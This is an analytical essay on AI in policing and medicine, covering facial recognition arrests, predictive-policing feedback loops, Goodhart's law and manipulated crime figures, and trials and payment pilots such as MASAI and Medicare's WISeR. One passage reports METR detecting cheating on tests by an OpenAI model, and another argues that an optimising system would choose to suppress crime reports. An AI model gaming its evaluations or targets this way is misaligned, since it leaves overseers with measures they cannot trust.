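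McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, reports a woman's claim that police in North Dakota had her jailed for half a year because of a false facial recognition match. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States linked to the technology in recent years. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue a detective over such an arrest, ruling that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

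The dozen known wrongful arrests are few compared with the thousands of arrests that police credit to facial recognition, and witnesses also identify innocent people. But a wrongful arrest becomes known only when somebody proves the mistake. An innocent man with no record of where he was that day may plead guilty to get home sooner, and the match will then be counted as correct.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

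Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody assaulted him on a night out. The second arrest produced another photograph, which he fears will lead to more false matches. His case is a small example of a feedback loop, in which police activity creates records that direct later police activity.

The loop can also affect whole districts. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, and the police have recorded 11 offences in district A and 9 in district B. Each month the software sends seven patrols to the district with more recorded offences and three to the other. Every patrol finds two offences wherever it goes.

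| Month | Total recorded in A | Total recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 9 | 55% |
| 1 | 25 | 15 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 39 | 21 | 65% |
| 3 | 53 | 27 | 66% |
| 12 | 179 | 81 | 69% |

After a year, A appears to have more than twice as much dealing as B. The software has turned a chance difference of two offences into a permanent difference in how the police treat the two neighbourhoods. The chief may still take the result as proof that the software works, since it predicted more offences in A and officers found them there.

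The loop is much weaker for crimes that residents report themselves. If the software also counted 20 burglary reports a month from each district, A would supply 34 of 60 new records each month, or 57 per cent, instead of 70 per cent. A department could also divide the offences that patrols find by the number of patrols. Fourteen offences from seven patrols and six from three both come to two per patrol, showing that the districts are alike. Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that such a correction can stop the loop. The correction requires accurate records of where officers went and some patrols in every district.

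Researchers disagree about how much the feedback loop matters. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published version of PredPol's method on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that drug use was similar in both groups. PredPol said that its customers did not use it for drug crime. In 2018, Brantingham and colleagues returned to the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when police used the program's maps and days when they used the analysts'. This gives some reassurance that the program was no worse than the analysts, but both relied on the same department's records, so any bias in those records could have affected both maps.

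### A trial of a combined system

The closest evidence on joining health and police data comes from Cardiff, and it involved no AI. Hospital staff asked injured people where they had been attacked and with what weapon, removed the names and passed the details to the police and the council. Curtis Florence and colleagues reported in 2011 that hospital admissions for violence fell from seven to five a month per 100,000 people, but rose from five to eight in similar cities. The police learned which streets and bars were dangerous without seeing anyone's medical record. Advocates of a combined system would therefore have to show that identified records prevent more crime than anonymous ones.

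A convincing trial would randomly assign towns to three groups with equal budgets. The first would spend the money on ordinary officers and Cardiff-style anonymous injury data. The second would add AI tools for the police, paid for by hiring fewer officers, and the third would also give the system health records that identify patients. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the AI tools, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of linking policing to healthcare. Without the first group, a government might mistake the effect of extra money for the effect of the software.

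The main result should come from a survey that asks residents whether they have been victims of crime. Recorded crime is unsuitable because the system could change what the police write down, as the next section discusses. Hospital figures would be a useful check in the first two groups, but in the third they could fall simply because injured people avoided a hospital that shared their names with the police. Researchers would also need to survey neighbouring towns, in case offenders moved there, and count wrongful stops and arrests.

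The trial would have to be large. Suppose 10 per cent of residents are victims in a normal year, and the system would reduce this to 9 per cent. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall requires about 13,500 respondents per group if each person's risk is independent. But people in the same town share gangs and a police chief, so their risks are related. If that made the necessary sample 3.5 times as large, and researchers surveyed 500 people per town, each group would need about 95 towns, or 285 across three groups. Philadelphia's trial had five districts in each group. Surveying every town before the trial began would reduce the number needed, but probably not to anywhere near five per group.

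A government could run such a trial while introducing the system by choosing at random which towns get it first, then comparing them with the remaining towns for several years before those join. Even the full trial would not test Bostrom's argument, because attacks that could destroy a city are too rare to measure in 285 towns.

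## What low crime figures show and what they hide

A government that skipped such a trial would probably judge the system by recorded crime, which the police already count every month. That figure depends on victims and police officers as well as on offenders:

recorded crime = offences committed × share reported × share recorded

Victims don't report every offence, and the police don't record every offence reported to them. The invented figures below describe a city in one year and three possible versions of the next.

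| | Offences | Share reported | Share recorded | Recorded crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 50% | 80% | 4,000 |
| Crime halves | 5,000 | 50% | 80% | 2,000 |
| Crime stays the same | 10,000 | 40% | 50% | 2,000 |
| Crime falls and trust rises | 8,000 | 70% | 90% | 5,040 |

Recorded crime halves in both the second and third rows, but residents are safer only in the second. In the last row, offending falls by a fifth while recorded crime rises by 26 per cent, because more victims call the police and officers record more of the crimes reported to them.

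A system designed to minimise recorded crime would score the second and third rows equally and choose the cheaper one. Making the online form for reporting a theft long and tedious costs much less than catching thieves. A system that detected every offence might also discourage reports without anyone intending it. For example, a man who keeps cannabis in his flat may not report a burglary.

### Two checks on police figures

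Victim surveys don't rely on police records. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which began in 1982, asks a random sample of people in ordinary households which crimes they have suffered in the past year, whether or not they told anyone. It misses murder, because the victims can't answer, as well as shoplifting and most drug offences. It also leaves out people who live on the street or in prison, many of whom suffer a lot of crime.

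Surveys are also poor at measuring rare crimes. Suppose 30,000 people answer, and one person in 1,000 suffers a particular crime each year. The survey should find about 30 victims, but chance alone could make it 20 or 40, so researchers could easily miss a real fall of a fifth.

Homicide counts are the other common check on police figures. They are useful because a body is hard to ignore, and doctors and coroners record the death separately from the police. But a murder can be recorded as a missing person case if the killer hides the body, and a better ambulance service saves some victims, so attacks that would have been murders are counted as assaults. Homicides are also too rare to be a good guide to burglary or fraud.

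Homicide counts can differ even when nobody has manipulated them. Washington DC had 126 homicides in 2025 by its police department's count and 116 in the FBI's national system. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) explains that both are correct because the two systems use different definitions, dates and units.

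### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually take Goodhart's law to mean that turning a measure into a target makes it unreliable. In the same decade the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor.

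*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can become misleading when it is used as a target. In the first, called regressional, choosing the best scores also means choosing the luckiest. Suppose chance accounts for half the variation between police precincts in how much recorded crime falls. If one precinct's recorded fall is 20 points larger than average, its real fall was probably only about 10 points larger than average. This happens even when everyone is honest, and no choice of measure avoids it completely.

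Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at the extremes. Few reports mean little crime in most neighbourhoods, but on a street where nobody ever calls the police, residents may be too afraid of a gang to do so. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this kind of failure often comes with little or no warning.

Causal failure occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what it was supposed to track. Towns with few reported burglaries usually have few burglaries, but closing the desk where people report them reduces only the reports.

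The adversarial kind involves people with their own aims. In a well-known story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a police commander who wants a promotion can have a stolen phone recorded as lost property.

A target can do more damage the further its measure can drift from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing the measure further eventually becomes useless if very large gaps between measure and goal are rare enough, and harmful if they are more common. Recorded crime seems closer to the harmful case, since a police force could reduce its figures almost to zero by refusing to take reports, however much crime there was.

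### Why a stronger optimiser makes it worse

Manheim and Garrabrant expect these effects to grow the harder someone optimises the measure. Suppose one in 100 possible ways of running a police force works mainly by discouraging people from reporting crime, and that these methods lower recorded crime more than any honest method does. A commander who considers five methods has about a 5 per cent chance of finding one of them. Software that compares 1,000 is almost certain to find one, and will choose it because it produces the lowest crime figure. The commander might also reject such a method out of shame or fear of prosecution, whereas the software would reject it only if its designers had thought to penalise it.

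Current AI models exploit the way people score them. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR also estimated the longest software task the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

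AI could also make crime figures more accurate. A language model could read every report a force receives and flag those where the recorded offence doesn't match the description, such as a phone snatching recorded as "lost property". Few forces have enough staff to do this by hand. But the model would have to be run by somebody who gains nothing from low figures. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General notes that people have a built-in incentive to influence crime figures that measure their own performance. Using one system both to direct the police and to classify offences would recreate that conflict of interest.

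### CompStat

In 1994 New York's police commissioner, William Bratton, introduced CompStat, regular meetings at which senior officers questioned precinct commanders about the latest crime figures for their areas. At least a third of the 515 largest American police departments adopted something similar, according to a Rutgers review of *The Crime Numbers Game*, a book critical of CompStat. City Journal, which defends CompStat, credits it with making commanders answer for crime in their precincts.

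John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman believe that commanders learned from CompStat meetings to falsify their crime figures. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2016) analysed an anonymous survey of 1,770 retired officers, some of whom had left before CompStat began. More than half of the recent retirees knew of manipulation, according to the Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?*. The New York Times reported that, in an earlier survey, some retired commanders described colleagues going to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file a complaint, or to change their story so that the offence would count as less serious.

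The police department disputed the survey's methods. The Marron Institute also points out that respondents chose whether to take part, and officers with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. The survey can't be used to measure how often manipulation happened, because 50 retirees who remember the same notorious case would give 50 positive answers. Bratton accepted that some officers manipulated figures, but thought the broader evidence showed that the fall in crime was real.

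He was probably right about the overall trend. Murders in New York fell from 2,245 in 1990 to about 330 in 2014. The criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures with the health department's death records and with insurance claims for stolen cars, and found that they matched closely.

Eterno and Silverman could still be right about the manipulation. If crime really fell by 60 per cent while the share of crimes recorded fell from 90 to 80 per cent, recorded crime would fall by 64 per cent, so manipulation would exaggerate a large real fall only slightly. Manipulation matters much more in comparisons from one year to the next. If offending doesn't change and the share recorded falls from 80 to 76 per cent, recorded crime falls by 5 per cent, which may be enough to get a commander through a difficult meeting.

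### Unrecorded crime in England and Wales

New York's critics relied mainly on what officers remembered, whereas HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, checked the records. Its *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* (2014) examined over 8,000 reports of crime and estimated that forces had failed to record 19 per cent of crimes, or over 800,000 a year. The police were worst at recording some of the most serious offences. They left out a third of violent crimes and over a quarter of sexual offences, and the inspectors found 37 unrecorded rapes, Professional Security reported. In one case described by Public Sector Executive, social workers told the police that a father had bruised his seven-year-old son with a wooden spoon. The police recorded no crime, although the social workers had already taken steps to protect the boy.

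Deliberate fraud may explain only a small part of this. According to Public Sector Executive, the inquiry rejected claims that officers came under pressure to manipulate figures, yet 39 per cent of those who made recording decisions reported performance and other pressures. In the NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), Jeff Farrar, the police service's lead on crime recording, named workload, target culture and poor understanding of the rules as causes. An assault is missing from the total whether an officer hid it or forgot to record it because of exhaustion.

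The inspectorate later estimated that forces recorded about 92 per cent of reported crimes, up from 81 per cent. That improvement alone would raise recorded crime by about 14 per cent, even if the number of reported offences stayed the same. A minister who had set a target for reducing recorded crime would then have punished forces for recording it more honestly. The British government plans to bring back national police targets, and the same problem could arise if it chose recorded crime as the measure.

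### The dispute over Washington's figures

In August 2025 President Trump took control of Washington's police department, claiming that violent crime was getting worse and that the city had published fake figures. Federal prosecutors then reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and concluded that misclassification had made crime look "artificially lower", according to Fox News. In December, Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee (2025) blamed the police chief, Pamela Smith, for pressuring her commanders. Five days later, the committee's Democratic staff replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) that crime really had fallen since 2023.

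The police department's own investigation supported part of the Republican account. According to The Washington Times (2026), it found that senior officers had reclassified hundreds of crimes as lesser offences, and several police leaders described a "culture of fear" under Smith. Prosecutors charged nobody, but the department put 13 officers on leave.

The inspector general examined how such changes could go unnoticed. Until 2013, a separate unit in the department checked whether the recorded offence matched the officer's description and could send reports back for correction. The department closed the unit and did not replace it. In August 2025, a supervisor who thought three calls concerned one event told a dispatcher to give them a single case number. The calls concerned three burglaries, and the department recorded them properly only because the dispatcher asked about them. Staff told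 the inspectors that such mistakes were uncommon, but the inspectors did not test whether the published figures were accurate.

Homicides are the best evidence of what happened to crime. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* describes them as perhaps the hardest crime to conceal, and they fell each year from 274 in 2023 to 126 in 2025. Violent crime as a whole fell by 35 per cent in 2024, according to the police department's figures. If officials had hidden 300 violent offences that year and none the year before, the real fall would still have been about 30 per cent. Trump's claim that violence was rising therefore looks wrong, although the city's exact percentages are not very reliable.

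### Hospital waiting times

Health services can distort their figures too. In the early 2000s, the government gave each English hospital trust between zero and three stars, depending largely on a few key targets such as maximum waiting times. It publicly named those with no stars as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe this as targets combined with "an element of terror". They argue that the system relied on the assumptions that part of the service could represent the whole and that gaming the targets didn't matter.

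The method shortened waits. Nicholas Timmins, a health policy writer quoted by LSE, says waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily". Long waits remained more common in Wales, which did not publish star ratings or threaten managers in the same way. Patients waiting in pain for a new hip were better off under the English system.

Some hospitals met the targets dishonestly. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients. Other hospitals harmed patients without misreporting their figures. Bristol Eye Hospital shortened the wait for first appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, so an audit against the targets would have found nothing wrong. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that an estimated 25 patients had lost some of their sight over two years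 because of the delays.

### El Salvador

Homicides in El Salvador have fallen far too much for bad counting to explain the drop. The country had 6,656 homicides in 2015, 2,398 in 2019, 496 in 2022 and 82 in 2025, according to Infobae's *El Salvador experimenta descenso sostenido en homicidios durante la última década* (2026). The rate per 100,000 people fell from 106 in 2015, one of the highest in the world outside a war, to 1.3 in 2025. Police counted seven killings between 1 January and 15 February 2026, according to Infobae's *El Salvador acumula 39 días sin homicidios en los primeros meses* (2026). At that pace, the rate for 2026 would be about 0.9.

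President Nayib Bukele's government attributes El Salvador's fall in killings to the state of emergency it began in March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days. The emergency lets the police arrest people without a warrant. El Salvador used soldiers, police and prisons rather than an AI system, but it is the clearest recent case of a state greatly reducing killings by locking people up. An AI system designed only to minimise homicide might use the same method.

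Swissinfo's *El Salvador reduce en un 28 % los homicidios con 82 casos* (2026) reports that the official homicide count excludes suspected gang members killed by police in confrontations, suspected criminals killed by citizens, and any skeletons found. Earlier governments counted all three. The security minister announced the 2025 total at a press event where he took no questions.

Deaths in prison are also disputed. Estado de Minas' *Homicídios em El Salvador caem para seu nível mais baixo, segundo governo* (2026) reports a Salvadoran rights group's count of 473 people who had died in prison under the emergency by the end of 2025, or about 126 a year. Counting every such death as a homicide would exaggerate, since some people died of illness, but it would raise the 2025 homicide rate only from 1.3 to about 3.3. The government would have to conceal more than 2,300 killings a year to hide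 a return to the 2019 level.

The emergency can't account for the whole decline. Homicides had already fallen by 64 per cent between 2015 and 2019, and there were 1,147 in 2021, the last full year before the emergency. American officials and Salvadoran journalists attribute some of the fall under Bukele before the emergency to secret deals between his government and the gangs, which he denies.

The loss of liberty has been very large. By October 2026 the authorities had detained 93,000 people, about 1.5 per cent of the population, and almost 82,000 of them had not been tried, according to Zócalo's *Casi 82 mil detenidos en la "guerra" antipandillas de El Salvador* (2026). Even if the emergency caused the entire fall from 1,147 killings to 82, about 77 people are awaiting trial for each killing it prevents in a year.

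Many Salvadorans evidently think the exchange is worthwhile. Swissinfo reports that Bukele's approval remains high, and in 2024 he won re-election with about 85 per cent of the vote. Polls may overstate support in a country where the police can arrest anyone, but fear of the police is unlikely to explain such a large majority. The gangs extorted shopkeepers and transport workers and killed those who refused to pay. People who no longer live under that threat have gained freedom in every sense used here.

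El Día's *El miedo ahora es otro* ("The fear now is different", 2026) describes life in La Campanera, a neighbourhood in El Salvador that the Barrio 18 gang used to control. It includes a photograph of Marta Elena González holding a portrait of her son, who died after his arrest under the country's state of emergency. Residents now depend on the tolerance of the police, as they once did on the gang's. The emergency shows little sign of ending. By January 2026 the authorities had extended it 46 times, even though the government said it had already broken up the gangs' operations.

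### Whether a fuller measure would help

A homicide rate of 1.3 leaves out the 82,000 people held without a trial. A fuller measure would include harms the police cause, such as wrongful stops, detention and fear of officers. The toy objective at the start grouped most of these under interference and assumed somebody could count them accurately.

Each new count has the same weakness as recorded crime. If the state counts a detention as wrongful only when a judge clears the prisoner, it can reduce the count to zero by holding no trials. El Salvador has released about 8,000 of the first 91,000 detainees as innocent, or nearly 9 per cent. If the same share of those still untried were innocent, the count would miss about 7,200 innocent people. Counting every day that anyone spends in custody before a conviction would be safer, because it requires no judgement about guilt.

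Wrongful stops are harder to count. An officer who searches a man and finds nothing can choose not to record the search. Researchers could ask residents how often the police have stopped them and whether they fear officers, but frightened people may give a reassuring answer to a stranger who knows where they live.

Adding a term to a goal protects whatever the term measures. If Bristol Eye Hospital had faced a target for follow-up appointments, fewer patients would probably have lost their sight. But its managers would have had to find the time somewhere else, perhaps by shortening each consultation. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out a mathematical version of this problem in 2020. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarises their work as showing that leaving some of people's preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI uses resources as efficiently as possible.

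Efficiency makes the omission worse. Suppose a police force has 1,000 hours a week for five duties, and its performance measure covers only four of them. Human managers will usually leave some time for the fifth out of habit or decency, but a perfect optimiser will give it none as long as another hour improves any of the other four. Adding the fifth duty to the measure protects it, but there may be a sixth that nobody thought to list, such as sitting with a bereaved family. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise expect several measures together to fail in much the same ways as one.

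Adding more measures therefore reduces the damage without removing its cause. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends combining several measures with outside audits, accounts from people the system affects, and a role for those people in designing it. In policing, independent researchers could interview people whom officers had stopped, including those who never complained.

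Governments could also keep one good measure of crime out of the system's objective, such as a victim survey run by independent statisticians. A large fall in recorded crime with no fall in the survey's figures would suggest that the city was in the third row of the table. The survey would stay useful only while nobody optimised for it. Ministers would be optimising for it if they retrained the software each time the survey results disappointed them and kept whichever version produced the best results.

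## Whether automated medical decisions improve care

Researchers can test software more easily in medicine than in policing, because they can randomly assign patients to it and then count how many fall ill. Medical software can decide whether someone has a disease, which treatment they should have, and whether an insurer will pay for it. Success at one of these decisions is weak evidence of success at the others. A program that spots tumours well may still be bad at choosing between surgery and drugs, and its accuracy with tumours is not a reason to let it decide whether an insurer pays for either.

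### Finding disease

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

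Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They had followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screen and the next scheduled one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
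| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The small difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the AI group did not do much worse, and it showed that. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was larger than chance would readily explain. False alarms were about as common in both groups, and radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings.

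Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led only to unnecessary treatment. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die when AI is used.

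A radiologist also looked at every mammogram in the MASAI trial. The trial therefore supports letting software decide how radiologists divide their time, but it did not test letting software diagnose alone.

A good tool can also fail because doctors don't use it. In a British trial called TRICORDER, researchers gave 96 of 205 general practices a stethoscope with software that checks for heart disease. Those practices did not diagnose heart failure more often than the rest, and many had largely stopped using the device within a year. Patients examined with it were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, but doctors may have chosen patients they already suspected of having it. A central system could require doctors to use such a stethoscope, which is one of the better arguments for centralisation in medicine.

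Doctors who rely on software may lose some of their own skill. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. Before its introduction, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. A few months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not randomised, and a heavier workload might explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a health service that used AI for detection would find it increasingly hard to stop.

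### Choosing treatment

Warnings from software probably saved lives in at least one hospital trial. In 2024, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues in Taiwan reported on nearly 16,000 patients who had an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The software warned half of the doctors when a recording suggested a high risk of death, and those doctors decided what to do. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of their patients had died, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other doctors' patients.

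In 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues reported a trial of AI advice on treatment in which 92 doctors, half of whom had help from the language model GPT-4, worked through written cases. Doctors with the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and the model alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. But the written cases supplied the relevant facts, which doctors in practice have to get from patients who may be frightened or forgetful.

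In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits in which some clinicians had software that read their notes during the visit and warned them if something seemed wrong. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found that clinicians with the software made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. In the group with AI, 3.8 per cent of patients later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, but chance could explain this difference. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so detecting a benefit might take a much larger study.

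Incorrect AI advice can worsen doctors' diagnoses. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors received advice from a language model, and researchers planted errors in the advice on half of one group's cases. That group's diagnostic score was 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the group whose advice had no planted errors, even though all the doctors had been trained to use AI.

A chatbot that identifies illnesses accurately on its own can be much less accurate when patients use it without a doctor. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge, because users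 left out important details or misread the answers. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions, but the result is still a reason not to judge a medical system by its exam marks.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has gone further than these trials. In January 2026 the state announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew existing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The scheme covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, but excludes injections, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and painkillers that people might misuse. The software asks about symptoms and side effects, then either renews the prescription for $4 or refers the patient to a doctor.

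Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start automating, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. Delay can also cause harm, since someone who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets. The main risk is that something has changed since the last prescription. For example, the patient's kidneys may have become weaker, so that a dose that was safe last year no longer is.

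Under Utah's announced plan, doctors would check the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drugs before the software acted alone. If they found no serious mistakes, the state could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1.2 per cent, which would still allow as many as 12,000 serious mistakes in a million renewals. The early checks can therefore reveal a system that often makes serious mistakes, but they can't show that a system is safe enough for a whole country. Utah would have to keep checking a sample of renewals for as long as the software prescribed.

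Doctronic said its AI agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. This is the company's own figure, and it covers urgent care rather than prescription renewal. A fairer test would randomly assign patients to have their prescriptions renewed by software or by a doctor, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions.

### Medicare's payment pilot

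In January 2026 the United States also began its largest public test of AI in payment decisions, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The pilot is run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. It brings prior authorisation, a payer's approval before a treatment, to traditional Medicare, which had rarely required it. Private insurers use prior authorisation routinely. Those in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, made almost 53 million such decisions in 2024 (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*).

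WISeR covers six states and is due to run until the end of 2031. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists a different contractor for each state: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington. The services under review include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implants that stimulate nerves, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counts 13 services, while Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) counts 41, presumably because some lists group related procedures together. Emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay are exempt.

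CMS had good reason to look for waste. Medicare spent an estimated $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). Skin substitutes were the most striking case. KFF, a health policy research group, calculated that their average price per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, Financial Express reports. By then they accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent nationally on the services now in WISeR.

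However, Medicare can correct a price increase without AI. In January 2026 it also began paying a flat rate of about $127 per square centimetre for most skin substitutes, which CMS expected to cut spending on them by nearly 90 per cent. The flat rate may therefore eliminate most of the spending that made the WISeR list look so wasteful, without anyone reviewing a patient's file.

### How a request is decided

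The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, explains the procedure in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026). A doctor can ask the contractor for approval before treating the patient. If the contractor agrees, Medicare will generally pay. If it refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A doctor who treats the patient despite a refusal will have the bill rejected and can then appeal.

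The doctor can also treat the patient without making the request. The contractor then examines the claim before Medicare pays it, so the doctor risks not being paid. Before WISeR, fewer than 1 per cent of Medicare claims went through manual review.

CMS requires a licensed clinician to make every final refusal, but not every approval. Cohere, one of the pilot's six contractors, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that opposes the pilot. If all six contractors kept to this, software could speed up approvals without making any final refusals.

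### Pay for claims that Medicare does not pay

The contractors earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Courthouse News quotes EFF as saying this share can reach 20 per cent, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at up to 25 per cent. A contractor earns nothing from a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal, and low quality scores reduce its payments by 5 to 10 per cent, according to records EFF obtained.

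Suppose a contractor receives 100 requests for a $1,000 treatment, and 70 of them meet Medicare's rules. The contractor keeps 20 per cent of the savings, or $200 for each refusal that stands. A careful contractor refuses only the 30 requests that break the rules. A strict one also refuses 20 valid requests, and loses 10 per cent of its pay because of a poor quality score. All the figures except the percentages are invented.

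| | Refused | Overturned on appeal | Refusals that stand | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful contractor | 30 | 0 | 30 | $6,000 |
| Strict, 5 patients win appeals | 50 | 5 | 45 | $8,100 |
| Strict, 17 patients win appeals | 50 | 17 | 33 | $5,940 |

Strictness remains worthwhile unless at least 17 of the 20 patients with valid requests win their appeals. That seems unlikely, because few people appeal. In Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients and doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of refusals, but won more than 80 per cent of those appeals.

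Losing an appeal is a weak deterrent because it only takes away money the contractor would not have earned by approving the request. A fine would be stronger. If a quarter of wrongly refused patients win on appeal, a wrong refusal is worth $150 to the contractor on average before any quality cut, so the fine for each overturned refusal would have to exceed $600 to make wrong refusals unprofitable. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026) reports that CMS has said it will penalise contractors for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. CMS can also withhold payments altogether.

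The example leaves out the clinician who must sign each refusal, the cost of reviews and the chance that the doctor will successfully resubmit a request. It shows an incentive, not what any contractor did. But Medicare's actuary also warned that the companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

Doctors have an incentive too, since a clinic earns money from an injection only if it gives one. Paying reviewers more when they refuse treatment is meant to counter that, but it leaves nobody whose pay depends on making the right decision for the patient. The regional companies that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing from a refusal, but they also have little reason to look hard for waste.

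### Refusals and delays

Approval rates in the first months were low. Federal and company officials estimated that Texas doctors got approval on the first try for 62 per cent of requests, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed by HEALTH CARE un-covered. The same newsletter's *New Report* says one contractor in Washington state approved 47 per cent of the requests it decided up to 30 March. EFF found that two contractors together had refused over 20,000 requests in three months.

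These rates don't show how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose services that it thought doctors overused, so a fair reviewer should refuse them more often than ordinary treatments. A contractor may also refuse a request because a document is missing and approve it a week later. Finding the error rate would require independent clinicians to review a random sample of requests without knowing the contractor's decisions.

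The delays are better documented. Contractors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but internal reports obtained by EFF show that they often took longer, and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals used to take one day for urgent cases and three days for others but began taking 15 to 20 days, and nearly 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he had to make the five-hour round trip to his clinic twice for one injection because nobody had said he needed approval.

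EFF learned much of this by suing CMS in March 2026 under the freedom of information law. In September it published about 1,000 pages, including contracts, status reports and complaints from doctors. One doctor wrote that patients were crying in pain while they waited. The pages also contained a June 2025 planning document on possibly adding more urgent services later, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances.

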